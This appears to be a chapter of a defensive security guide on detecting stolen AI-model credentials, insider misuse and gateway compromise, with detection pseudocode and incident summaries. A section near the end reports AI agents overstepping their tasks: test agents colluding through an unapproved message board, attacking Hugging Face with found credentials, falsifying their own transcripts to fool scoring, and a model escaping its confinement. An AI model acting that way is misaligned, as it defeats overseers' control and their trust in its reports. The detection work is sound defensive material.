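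A defender can also score the whole sequence, which takes in more signs of a test and doesn't depend on the type of credential:

```
for each identity, over the past 24 hours:
    score = 0
    if GetCallerIdentity came from a new network:  score += 1
    if this was its first listing of models:       score += 2
    if the listing covered two or more regions:    score += 1
    if the identity then called a model:           score += 2
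    if it read the invocation-log settings:        score += 1
    if score >= 5:
        alert "possible credential validation"
```

The point values are invented, and a company would have to adjust them to its own logs. If the thief calls from a new network, `chat-widget` reaches 4 points after the second region and 6 after the model call. A new developer who lists models in one region from the office and then calls one gets 4 points and raises no alert. The same developer working from home for the first time gets 5, which raises an alert that someone will have to follow up.

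For an identity like `chat-widget`, which runs one finished program, a company can use a stricter rule that alerts on the first listing of any kind. That rule would have raised an alert two seconds before the model call, and it also catches a seller who lists the models but never runs one. For the `analyst` role, most of its alerts would be false alarms set off by real analysts.

Google's incident responders saw even smaller tests. Antipov (2026) reports in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* that thieves limited the answer to one token, which confirmed that a key worked without causing a jump in activity. Duggan says Google also advises looking for requests with the temperature set to zero, which makes a model's answers less random.

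These settings are harder to find than the advice suggests. When a call succeeds, the length limit appears in the invocation log, which is off by default. CloudTrail may show only the model's name. In Sysdig's case, CloudTrail showed an invalid limit only because AWS's error message gave the permitted range. Legitimate programs also use both settings. One that sorts messages into "yes" and "no" may need only one token, and many use a temperature of zero to get consistent answers. A one-token request from an identity that normally requests several hundred is better evidence than either setting alone.

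### Checks on logging

In the 2024 case, the attackers also called `GetModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration`, which shows whether the account owner stores prompts and responses, and where. Brucato links this call to OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that lets many people share a pool of AI accounts without seeing the credentials. According to its documentation, the program won't use an AWS key with logging enabled, for the sake of "privacy". A client matching this program also tried to use models during the attack.

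Turning on invocation logs may therefore drive some resellers away as well as record what the others do. It is a weak deterrent, because another reseller may not check, and an intruder with enough permissions can turn the logs off. Turning them off creates a `DeleteModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration` event, which deserves an immediate alert unless the company planned the change. CloudTrail's free 90-day event history records this event, and the intruder can't turn that history off.

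Reading the settings is a useful signal when the caller is a program that only runs models. `chat-widget` works the same way whether or not AWS stores its prompts, so it has no need to read the settings. Compliance scanners read them for legitimate reasons, and some read every setting in an account each night. These scanners normally run under one or two known roles, so a company can exempt those roles from this check.

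### Activation and new identities

The tools in Datadog's study recognize a particular error about "use case details". From this error, the thief can presumably infer that the credential works but the owner hasn't yet submitted the form required for some of Anthropic's models. The log would show the failed test, possibly followed by a `PutUseCaseForModelAccess` event. A developer trying Claude for the first time can produce the same two events, so a defender can check them against the company's plans. Alerts on activation catch this step even when the failed test goes unnoticed.

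Intruders also create identities and keys to keep their access if the owner revokes the first credential. In one of Google's cases, an attacker disguised a backdoor account as an internal billing tool, according to Heaton. In another, a group that Google calls UNC6993 got in through a misconfigured service account key and tried to create more keys. Wiz recommends searching CloudTrail for `CreateUser` and `CreatePolicy` events where the new user or policy name matches patterns from known attacks. This takes little effort, but an attacker can easily choose a new name. Checking who created an account works for any name, including one that resembles an internal tool.

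Sugue reports that the attacker who kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts also watched the cloud's billing page to measure the cost to the victim. Each service account would have had little history from which to build a baseline. But total use across the victim's cloud account would still have risen, and the log would have shown service accounts being repeatedly created and deleted. Test systems also create and delete accounts automatically, but they normally do so from a known pipeline and have no reason to read billing data.

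Duggan mentions an earlier case in which attackers linked their own cloud projects to victims' billing accounts and ran a model in them. The model calls would then appear in the attackers' logs, not the victims'. A victim could find only the billing change and the charges, so an alert for new projects under a billing account is useful even to a company that logs every model call.

### Google's cases and the resale market

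Google and Mandiant's report of November 2, 2026 covers incidents in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. According to its main figures, quoted in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026), fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and the total at some organizations reached $1 million before they cut off the access. As Duggan points out, Google doesn't give the number of victims, so these are large cases it chose to report, not averages.

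One attacker made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, according to Heaton, a rate of over 17 a second. CyberInsider reported that Sysdig recorded over 85,000 Bedrock requests on July 11, 2024, which was considered a spike at the time but averaged about one a second.

Google's figures of 500,000 calls and nearly $1 million in token costs passed to one victim come from the same case. Duggan and Antipov connect both with Jet Night, a service that resells access to models, while Sugue gives them in separate sentences without linking them. None of the three says that the million dollars built up within the eight hours. The charges probably built up over a longer period that included the burst, because if the victim had lost nearly $1 million in eight hours, Google would hardly have described its worst days as "exceeding $100,000". Dividing the total by the number of calls, which gives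 about $2 a call, therefore probably overstates what each call cost.

Google calls services such as Jet Night "LLM Mixers". One group of criminals steals the credentials, and the mixer pools them behind a gateway and sells subscriptions. According to Duggan, Jet Night charged about $60 a month for a plan it described as unlimited, while a legitimate equivalent costs $100 to $250. At that price, the usage billed to that one victim equals more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions. This supports Google's conclusion that the business is profitable only because someone else pays for the models. Jet Night has announced outages to its customers, and Google thinks these happen when victims notice the theft and revoke their keys.

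Resale of stolen access leaves a recognizable pattern in the victim's logs. Customers' requests pass through the reseller's servers, so CloudTrail may show calls at all hours from a few source addresses and one kind of client software. If the victim has invocation logs, they will contain prompts on many unrelated subjects, in different languages, from people unconnected to the company. A company's own gateway produces a similar mixture of users behind one address, so the defender needs to know which addresses and identities the company's gateways use.

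A mixer can also spread its traffic over many keys. If it divides 17 calls a second among 20 keys, each key makes fewer than one call a second, which may be below a per-identity limit. Counting calls across the whole account helps when several of the keys belong to the same victim. When each key comes from a different company, each victim sees only a small share of the traffic, so the new source and software are better evidence than the volume.

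### AI agents that steal keys

Some thieves use the access themselves. On November 13, 2026, Amazon's threat intelligence team reported on criminals' use of ARTEX, an open-source AI tool made for security testing. According to Heaton, Amazon ran decoy servers that looked like AI services and received requests from ARTEX agents between October 3 and November 5. The requests contained the agents' notes on the campaigns they were carrying out.

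In the largest campaign, the agents stole AI keys and ran on models billed to those keys. An agent has to send a model enough text to continue its task, so the victim's invocation logs for a stolen key could contain the thief's plans and the names of other targets.

The agents graded each key by whether it worked and what it gave access to. They gave a low value to any key that had been public for more than 30 days, although Truffle found that most leaked AWS keys keep working for years. The agents may have been looking for keys that other thieves hadn't already used up. Their low rating doesn't make an old leaked key safe, since another thief can apply a different rule.

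Speed can be a sign of an automated intrusion. Elastic's *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* describes a 16-day intrusion, run by an AI system called CyberStrikeAI, that involved eight AWS identities in four accounts. The calls in the title came at a rate of almost 400 a second, far faster than a person can type commands. It's unclear from Elastic's summary whether any of the calls ran a model, so the case is evidence of how an AI-run intrusion looks in CloudTrail but not of LLMjacking.

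A defender could count how many different functions one identity calls within a second and compare that with the identity's history. Deployment software is the main legitimate cause of such bursts, because it often checks dozens of resources at once. It normally uses its own role, so the same burst from `chat-widget` would be very hard to explain. The rule would miss an agent that waits between calls, and an attacker has time to wait when the intrusion lasts 16 days.

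In another case, Sysdig found that an intruder took credentials from public S3 storage, used AI to automate parts of the attack, moved through 19 AWS identities and then ran models on Bedrock at the victim's expense. Following each identity separately would have split that activity into 19 short histories. An investigator can join them using the shared source addresses and the `AssumeRole` events that connect one identity with the next.

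### A fast loss and a slow one

The same amount of stolen use can be obvious in one account and hard to see in another. The consulting firm KPMG describes a three-person development team in Mexico that usually paid $180 a month for Google Cloud. A thief used the team's key to run up more than $82,000 in charges for Gemini models in 48 hours, or about $41,000 a day compared with the usual $6. Almost any spending alarm would have caught this within minutes if the usage data had arrived quickly enough.

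METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lost less per day but took much longer to notice. In March 2026, attackers stole one of its keys for publicly available models and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 in credits, or about $29,000 a day (METR, 2026). METR published its account on August 31, and Duggan wrote about the case in September.

A researcher had put the key on a personal cloud server that ran AI agents. The server's control page, which the researcher had built largely with AI, was supposed to require a Google login, but a fault silently disabled the login and left the page open to the internet for several days. The attacker asked one of the agents for its key, and the agent revealed it. The attacker also added a login key to the server to keep access.

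METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed the usage. Its staff regularly run large evaluations and were used to odd rate-limit errors, many of which had nothing to do with high usage. Its internal dashboard didn't show rate-limited requests to all users. The model developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no growing bill for anyone to notice and no natural limit on spending. At the time, METR had no way to set a spending limit on such a key.

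A volume baseline might not have helped much. If an organization's normal use varies between $50,000 and $150,000 a day, an extra $29,000 is well within normal variation. METR's published account doesn't give its normal use, so it's unclear how much the theft stood out. The rate-limit errors were a possible clue, but years of harmless errors had made them easy to dismiss.

METR found the theft after its staff noticed that no evaluation accounted for the increase in usage. If every evaluation has an identifier and a planned number of calls, software can automate this check by subtracting the planned calls from the total and raising an alert on whatever remains. The theft continued at a roughly steady rate for 21 days, so even a weekly check could have cut the loss by about two thirds. Researchers would have to register even small experiments, because each unregistered one would trigger a false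 alert.

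## Insiders: legitimate access used for the wrong purpose

METR's staff found the theft because no planned evaluation accounted for the extra usage. A defender looking for insiders must likewise compare what a person did with what their work required, because the log may otherwise look normal. For example, the insurance company analyst in record 5 calls Sonnet 5.5 from the office with the usual software, but uses it to write reports for a private client.

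A masquerader, such as the intruder in record 4, has the owner's credential but usually not the owner's address, software or working habits. An insider already has all of these. They also know which models the credential can run, so they can skip the test calls that often reveal a thief.

One incident can involve both an insider and a masquerader. If an employee lends a key to a friend, the employee is the insider and the friend is the masquerader, whose calls may look unusual even if the employee's never did.

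### Comparing the calls with the job

Several features can still tell the two apart, though each also has innocent causes:

| Feature | Masquerader | Insider | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and software | Often new for this identity | The usual ones | Travel or an update |
| Comparison with colleagues | Unlike the owner's past calls | Like the person's own past, unlike colleagues' | A different specialty |
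| Employment dates | No connection | More activity before leaving, or old access used after a role change | Handing over work |
| Data in the prompt | Material from outside the company | Company records that the task doesn't need | An unusually large case |
| Calls per task | Calls that match no task | Too many calls for the work done | A difficult task |
| Model | Whichever the thief can sell or use | One that belongs to another project | An approved trial |

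The number of calls per task could expose the analyst in record 5. Suppose the company's analysts make a median of 30 calls per finished report, with a median absolute deviation of 3, and this analyst makes 50. If the private work has gone on for months, comparing the analyst with their own baseline gives a score near zero, because 50 is normal for them. Compared with colleagues, their robust z-score is 0.6745 × (50 − 30) / 3, or about 4.5, which is over the usual cutoff of 3.5. The analyst may just get the hardest reports, so the next step is to look at the reports. Since the analysts share a role, the company also has to set each session name to the employee's name so that it can count each person's calls.

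Someone who is about to leave may want to take material they will soon lose access to, so a company can get employment dates from the personnel department and lower its alert threshold between the resignation and the last day. The person may have copied material before giving notice, so a defender also has to search earlier logs. CloudTrail's free history goes back 90 days. A role change is easier to check, because an employee who moves from claims to marketing shouldn't be calling models as `claims-summary` a month later.

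The size of a prompt gives a clue to the data in it. If an analyst who normally sends 3,000 tokens per request sends 150,000 in one, that request could contain a few hundred pages of text. The audit log can't show what those pages said, but the storage log may show that the analyst opened 400 claim files in the previous hour, although their work involved only five.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) used a simulated company modeled on Google's published infrastructure to test how much connecting logs in this way helps. At a limit of ten false alarms a day, a detector that linked related identities found 81% of attacks that crossed several layers of the company's systems, compared with 62% without the links. For attacks confined to one layer, the links made little difference (66% with them, 63% without).

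Some bulk copying appeared in only one log, and the detectors missed it. Canale then added a baseline for the number of rows each identity read from each table at each hour of the day, and another for data copied between sites. Together, these baselines found 29 of 39 such cases without adding false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alerts on nightly backups. Because the new baselines were designed after this gap was found, they may do less well on cases nobody has examined yet.

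### How researchers test insider detection

Companies rarely publish logs of real insider cases, so most researchers use synthetic ones. The best known are the CERT datasets from Carnegie Mellon University, which record logins, file access, emails, web visits and connected devices at an invented company. Release r4.2 has 1,000 employees and 32,770,222 activities over about 17 months from January 2010, according to *Insight-LLM* (2025). Experts inserted 7,316 abnormal activities by hand for 70 of the employees. The larger release r5.2 has 2,000 employees, 99 of them malicious.

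The 70 insiders in r4.2 follow three scenarios. In the first, an employee who has never worked late or used a removable drive starts doing both, uploads data to WikiLeaks and soon leaves. In the second, an employee looks for a job with a competitor and copies far more data to a thumb drive than before. In the third, a disgruntled administrator steals a supervisor's password, logs in as the supervisor and sends an alarming email to the whole company.

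The insiders in these scenarios are easier to detect than the analyst in record 5. The first two change their own habits, and a baseline measures such changes. The administrator ends up masquerading as another user. A good result on r4.2 is therefore weak evidence that a detector can catch insiders whose behavior never changes.

Results from 2025 and 2026 show that detection depends strongly on how many false alarms a company will accept. On r4.2, Canale's behavior baselines found 89% of the insider cases but raised 291 false alarms a day. Fusion, which combines weak signals about the same person, found 46–47% with 1.5 to 5.4 false alarms a day.

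Fusion keeps a risk score *r* for each person and updates it whenever a detector reports something:

`new r = 1 - (1 - r) × (1 - w)`

Here *w* is the weight of the new signal. Two signals with a weight of 0.5 give a risk of 0.75, which is above Canale's alert threshold of 0.7. In the recommended version, the weight is `s / (1 + f/10)`, where *s* is the signal's original score and *f* is the number of times its rule fires each day. A signal with a score of 0.9 has a weight of 0.82 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.09 if the rule fires 90 times.

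The risk score also halves every six hours, so this method is poor at catching slow insiders. Someone who produces one signal with a weight of 0.4 each day never scores much above 0.4. A longer half-life would help, but in Canale's simulation, extending it from 1 hour to 24 raised false alarms from 9.7 to 120 a day.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports a similar figure on CERT r4.2. Its rule-based detector raised 79.72 false alarms a day, and a version that also required supporting evidence from behavior, email and the order of events raised 6.32. Over 17 months, the lower rate adds up to about 3,300 false alarms in a company with 70 insiders. The study describes CERT as real enterprise data and treats the result as a test of its method outside its own simulation. But CERT is also synthetic, so the result shows only that the method also works on another simulated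 company.

Language models can also be used to detect insider threats. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 381 normal log entries and four insider ones. Both models found all four, but the reported false-alarm rate was slightly above 10%, or about 38 false alarms for four real cases. At the same rate, the roughly 64,000 daily activities in r4.2 would produce over 6,000 false alarms a day.

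### Why synthetic insiders limit the conclusions

The people who simulate insiders decide what misconduct looks like, and a detector may learn their idea of it. Canale measured this effect by tuning the detection rules on sixteen attack types, then writing ten new ones. The best fusion method found 97% of attacks of the familiar types and 30% of attacks of the new types, which represent insider misuse that nobody anticipated.

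Synthetic employees are also too alike. Canale measured how unevenly activity was spread across people, on a scale where 0 means everyone does the same amount. The simulated company scored 0.05, while the reference data scored between 0.25 and 0.70. Real differences between colleagues make peer comparison harder, because an unusual amount of activity may just be part of someone's job. Canale repeated the test with more varied people, and the methods ranked in the same order.

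The same methods did much worse on real logs. Canale ran them on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include activity by a red team (testers who play attackers). The baselines raised 32,000 signals a day because real employees were constantly using machines for the first time. With 100 false alarms allowed a day, only one alert found the red team. The test used a single log without the identity tables that fusion relies on, and the red team behaved more like masqueraders than insiders, so the result doesn't settle how well the methods would detect real insiders.

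None of these data sets contains calls to AI models. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a newer synthetic benchmark that can generate companies of different sizes, points out that CERT predates language models and lacks workplace chat, software tickets and shared documents. It doesn't list model calls among the gaps. There doesn't seem to be a public data set with labeled insider misuse of hosted models, so a company that wants to know how often its detector is right has to test it on its own logs, for example by asking a few employees to act out agreed scenarios.

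### A careless employee

On July 13, 2025, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) published a script on the code-sharing site GitHub that contained a private key for xAI's models. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key gave access to at least 52 models, including one created four days earlier. GitGuardian, which scans public code for exposed credentials, first flagged the exposed key. The code came down after a security consultant emailed the employee, but the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity published its article the next day.

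A baseline of the employee's model calls would not have predicted this mistake, because it happened on GitHub, which the model service doesn't log, and the employee's earlier calls may have been proper. KrebsOnSecurity doesn't report any misuse of the key. If a stranger had used it, the logged calls would have been a masquerader's, and the defender would have needed the methods for stolen credentials.

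Scanning code for keys is the better control, especially if it runs before the code leaves the employee's computer. The alert also has to reach someone who can revoke the key, because removing the file doesn't remove copies that others have already made. A key with access to fewer models would also have limited the damage, since the script probably didn't need 52.

It was the second such leak that year. In May, KrebsOnSecurity had reported that an xAI key stayed on GitHub for two months and gave access to models custom-made for internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter/X. Its May article described the person responsible as an xAI employee, but its July article said it was a DOGE employee. For a defender, the length of the exposure matters more than the employer, because two months is plenty of time for someone to find and copy a key.

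### A contractor with access to a restricted model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and withheld it from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks, according to The Next Web. Later that month, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems.

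Much of the rest is unconfirmed. SiliconANGLE (2026) repeats a Bloomberg report that the users got in with the credentials of someone who worked for a contractor. According to VKTR, Anthropic had not said exactly how the users got access or whether it had been cut off. The kind of detection that applies depends on how they got in. A contractor who calls the model for their own purposes is an insider, while friends who use the contractor's login are masqueraders and may leave unfamiliar addresses or software in the log.

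Limiting a model to a few companies still leaves many people with access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security executive who thinks thousands of people could probably use the model. He considers a leak under those conditions nearly inevitable, and even a small risk per person would make one likely. If each of 3,000 people had a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%.

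The model's developer may see only that a call came from an approved vendor, while the vendor knows which employee was logged in. Neither record is enough alone. The developer can require the vendor to send an employee ID and a project number with each session, then check that the project is still open and includes the restricted model. It can also compare each contractor with others on the same project. Small projects have few people to compare, so the contract's limits on dates and tasks may be a better reference than a statistical baseline.

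### An AI agent that goes beyond its task

An AI agent can also be an insider. A company gives it credentials for a task, and the agent may use them, or others it finds, for something else. It may do this just because it is trying too hard to finish its task, without wanting money or bearing a grudge.

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills on a set of tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated through an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although they recognized that it was outside their tasks. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. A summary of the same title by one of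 the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that one agent found Hugging Face credentials and that, within hours of its later work, hundreds of agents were trying to get data.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. It blames both its own operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. During outside testing, a partner saw a later model, Mythos 5.1, exploit a flaw in the software that confined it and read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated that incident low severity.

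A company has one advantage with agents that it lacks with people. It can write down what each task needs before the task starts, then check every call against that list:

```
for each call made during an agent's task:
    if the credential was not issued for this task:
        alert "credential from outside the task"
    else if the service or model is not on the task's list:
        alert "action outside the task"
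    else if the task has already ended:
        alert "activity after the task"
```

This check doesn't need a baseline or any information about the agent's motives, but it does need a separate credential for each task, because agents that share one look the same in the log. The list also has to be complete, or the agent's legitimate work will trigger alerts. The first test fails if the agent takes a credential for an outside service such as Hugging Face, because calls to that service don't appear in the company's cloud log. To catch those calls, the company would also have to record the agent's network connections.

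Peer comparison works badly for copies of one agent, even when they do similar tasks, because many of them can join the same attack. When 700 agents do so, the comparison flags the agent that stays out.

The log also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. The OpenAI agents looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found false entries in about 7% of those it evaluated. The false entries were small, and Greenblatt writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were mostly trying to fool the scoring software. But a defender who relied on an agent's own account could still have been misled. CloudTrail's event history avoids this problem because an agent can't edit it.

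### The dispute over reading prompts

The prompt is often the only direct evidence of purpose. For record 5, it might contain the private client's name. But a log that captures this prompt also captures every other analyst's drafts and the medical details of people who have filed claims. The staff who can read the log become insiders with access to some of the company's most sensitive data.

AI companies and their customers have argued over a similar problem. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it began keeping business customers' prompts and responses for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives two reasons: stolen business credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic, and sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then deleting it immediately isn't enough.

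The first reason is weaker than the second. A provider can detect many thieves by their address, software or order of calls, without reading the text. But the text may be the only evidence left by an insider who splits a harmful project into harmless-looking questions.

Storing text also helps investigators find what an earlier search missed. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own security tests and found three incidents. In August 2026, it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts the first scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A 30-day retention limit would have erased the transcript of the fourth incident months earlier.

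Many customers, especially in regulated industries, objected to the 30-day retention period. Some handle legal documents, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see. OpenAI responded to the same concern with a system called Private Safety Processing, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this approach with Anthropic's policy. Private Safety Processing looks for patterns across related exchanges while the text stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption key. OpenAI's staff see only an alert's type and severity, while the customer sees the full alert and can choose to share the text.

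Anthropic has since announced a comparable option that lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud account. Automated systems check a rolling window of traffic and send any alerts to the customer, without review by Anthropic's staff. Customers have to provide the staff to investigate those alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The two companies now largely agree that software needs to look across many exchanges and that the customer should be able to hold the text. They differ on what the AI company receives, since OpenAI gets a limited signal it can use to decide whether to restrict a customer.

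Neither system is designed to catch the analyst in record 5. Anthropic's looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. Writing a consulting report is harmless in itself and breaks only the employer's rules, so the employer has to look for it.

### Legal limits and less intrusive checks

The law limits what employers can read, and the limits vary by country. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favor of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account, because the Romanian courts had failed to check whether the company had warned him about the extent of the monitoring or could have used a less intrusive method. The European Union's data protection law also limits personal data to what a stated purpose requires, which makes it hard to justify keeping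 every prompt in case one proves useful. US federal law generally allows monitoring with an employee's consent, and New York requires employers to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring.

A company can make an insider investigation less intrusive by starting with the records that contain no prompt or response text. If the number of calls per report or the employment dates give a specific reason for suspicion, an investigator can ask to read the prompts from the relevant days. The company can enforce this process by encrypting the invocation logs with a key that only a separate team can use. On AWS, CloudTrail records each use of such a key, so the company can also check who has been reading prompts.

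Software can read the prompts instead and pass on only a label, such as "unrelated to insurance". But the insider writes the prompts and can word them to mislead the software. Canale had an automated attacker add cover stories to the records that a language model reviewed, such as a claim that a team had authorized the activity. Among attacks that the models flagged without a cover story, a smaller Gemini model dismissed 22% after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 dismissed 17% after one attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that figure. An insider wouldn't normally see the model's verdict, so the figures for one attempt are probably closer to what an employer would face.

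Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, suggest using software to find attacks on AI applications. The software converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how far it lies from ordinary prompts. An employer could use the same method to find work on an unfamiliar subject, but it would miss the analyst if the private client were another insurance company. Embeddings need protection too, because it is sometimes possible to reconstruct text from them.

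The company can also ask employees to enter a report or claim number when they start a session. The number reveals much less than the prompt, and software can check that it exists and belongs to that employee. The analyst in record 5 could enter the number of a real report while doing private work, but the extra calls would raise that report's total above those of colleagues' reports.

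## When many users share one identity, and what logs miss

A claim number links a model call to a piece of work, but an investigator may still need to know who made the call. Attribution means tracing the identity in the log to the person or program that used it. For a call logged under `claims-summary`, the investigator has to find out whether the nightly job or the intruder from record 4 made it.

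Attribution is reliable when only one person or program could have used the credential at the time, and the caller couldn't have changed the company's record of who it was. It fails when people share a credential, someone has copied it, or nobody kept the record.

Separate keys can also fail to identify an intruder when nobody has stolen a key. In April 2026, Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, found a Google Cloud bill of about $18,400 on an account with a budget of about $7. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*, an outsider had sent over 60,000 requests through a project that Davies had published. A proxy authenticated those requests on Davies's behalf, so the outsider didn't need the key. Davies used a separate key for each project and had turned on audit logging. A separate key can show which project ran up the bill,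 but not who sent the requests through the proxy.

Source addresses have a similar limitation: they identify a machine, not the person using it. In a campaign that Google described in September 2026, attackers broke into one organization's cloud and used AI agents to collect thousands of credentials. Their traffic came from the victim's own addresses (SiliconANGLE, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, 2026), so anyone who traced it would have reached the victim first.

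### One role for 400 employees

Suppose the insurance company gives 400 employees access to models through a gateway. Each employee has a personal key for the gateway, which forwards all their requests to Bedrock under a single role. CloudTrail then records the same role, source address and client software for everyone.

The employees make about 50 calls a day each, or 20,000 in total. Because many of them are busy on the same days, the daily total has a standard deviation of 1,000. If a thief steals one employee's gateway key and makes 400 calls a day with it, traffic rises by 2%.

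| | Normal day | With the thief | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls, in CloudTrail | 20,000 (standard deviation 1,000) | 20,400 | z = 0.4 |
| One employee's calls, in the gateway's log | 50 (median absolute deviation 10) | 450 | robust z = 27 |

Nobody would investigate a score of 0.4, while 27 is far above the usual cutoff of 3.5.

Averaging the total over many days would eventually reveal the increase. If the daily variations are independent, the standard deviation of an *n*-day average is 1,000/√*n*, so an extra 400 calls a day reaches three standard deviations after about 56 days. By then the thief would have made over 22,000 calls. The company also couldn't be sure the increase was theft, since hiring eight employees would have the same effect.

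Per-user records can also fail to reveal a thief who has the keys of 40 employees and makes ten extra calls a day with each, since that gives a robust z-score of only 0.7. The defender would then need the source addresses and client software of the people calling the gateway, which only the gateway can record.

Someone who steals the gateway's own AWS credential can bypass the gateway and call Bedrock directly. If the thief makes 400 calls while the gateway makes 20,000, CloudTrail will record 20,400 calls and the gateway's log only 20,000. The operator can detect the extra calls by saving the request ID that AWS returns for each call and looking for IDs that appear in CloudTrail but not in the gateway's log. Comparing totals is less reliable because the gateway may retry failed calls or answer some requests from stored results, which also makes the totals differ.

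### Identifying users behind a gateway

The gateway can start a separate AWS session for each employee and use the employee's name as the session name. CloudTrail then records a caller such as:

`arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/gateway/j.rivera`

The gateway can reuse each session until its credentials expire instead of requesting new ones for every call. This method doesn't work if the gateway uses one long-term Bedrock API key for everyone, but the gateway can then put a user identifier in the request metadata of each `Converse` call. Bedrock copies that metadata to the invocation log if the owner has turned the log on. The identifier can be a random code for each employee, as long as the company keeps the list that matches codes to names.

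With either method, AWS records whatever name the gateway supplies and can't check it. An intruder who controls the gateway can attribute calls to any employee.

Giving each application its own credential requires less work. It doesn't identify the employee, but it lets the company compare the thief's calls with a smaller total. If the stolen gateway key belongs to an application that makes 2,000 calls a day with a standard deviation of 100, the extra 400 calls give a z-score of 4 instead of 0.4. The company can also revoke that application's credential without interrupting the others.

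Bedrock also lets a company create an inference profile for each application or team, with tags such as `team=claims`. When a program calls a model through the profile, AWS can list the cost under that tag. A thief who names the model directly avoids the profile, but the company can require profiles in its policy or raise an alert on any call made without one. Tags are mainly useful for finding which team's costs rose, and they don't identify anyone within the team.

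The gateway's log is usually the best source of per-user records. It should include the employee's key ID, source address and client software, as well as the model, token counts and AWS request ID. The company should copy these records to storage that the gateway can add to but can't edit, because an intruder may get into the gateway.

### A hijacked gateway

On June 12, 2026, the British cybersecurity company Darktrace detected cryptocurrency mining on an AWS server named LiteLLM-Proxy. The server ran LiteLLM, and its role had access to Bedrock, according to SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026). Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) adds that the server had downloaded a common mining program and repeatedly contacted known mining infrastructure. Darktrace found the intrusion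 through these connections.

The published accounts don't mention any model calls by the intruder, so this isn't a confirmed case of LLMjacking. If the intruder had called models from the server, CloudTrail would have recorded the usual role and address, and a check for credentials used outside their machine would have found nothing. The mining was easier to detect because a model gateway doesn't need to contact a mining network. More generally, a company can list the few outside services a gateway needs and alert on connections to anything else.

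An intruder can get more from a gateway than the model providers' keys. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* notes that gateways often handle authentication, logging and policy enforcement as well as access to models. The security company Brandefense points out that a LiteLLM gateway also holds the password to the database of users' keys, and that someone who can run code on the gateway gets all its secrets at once. If the gateway runs on an outside hosting platform, the platform has those secrets too. Wiz ran decoy AI servers for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

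An attacker could take over a LiteLLM gateway through CVE-2026-40217, a flaw that MITRE's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026) made public on April 10. The flaw let the attacker run their own code on the gateway through a feature for testing content filters. In the default configuration, the attacker first needed an administrator's credential for the gateway, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026). That requirement offers limited protection, since Wiz found that nearly one in ten exposed LiteLLM gateways accepted the example administrator key.

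Duggan instead describes the flaw as a way to turn an ordinary user's key into an administrator's. The security advisories don't support that description, so he may have confused this flaw with another. The advisory records also differ slightly on which version fixes the flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2601* (2026) recommends 1.83.11 or later, which is the safer choice. It also suggests blocking outside access to the test feature for companies that can't upgrade immediately.

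After upgrading, the company still has to find out whether anyone used the flaw. An intruder who ran code on the gateway could have changed its log, so investigators should start with copies stored elsewhere and with AWS's own records. The company should also replace every key the gateway held, because upgrading doesn't invalidate stolen keys.

### When a search finds nothing

An empty search result can mean that nobody called a model, that logging was off, or that the investigator searched the wrong region or service. Before treating it as evidence that nothing happened, the investigator should check that the log was recording at the time.

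A company can check its logging by making a small test call every hour in each region where it uses models. If a call doesn't appear in the log, something is wrong with the logging. The test needs its own identity so that nobody mistakes it for an attacker testing a stolen key.

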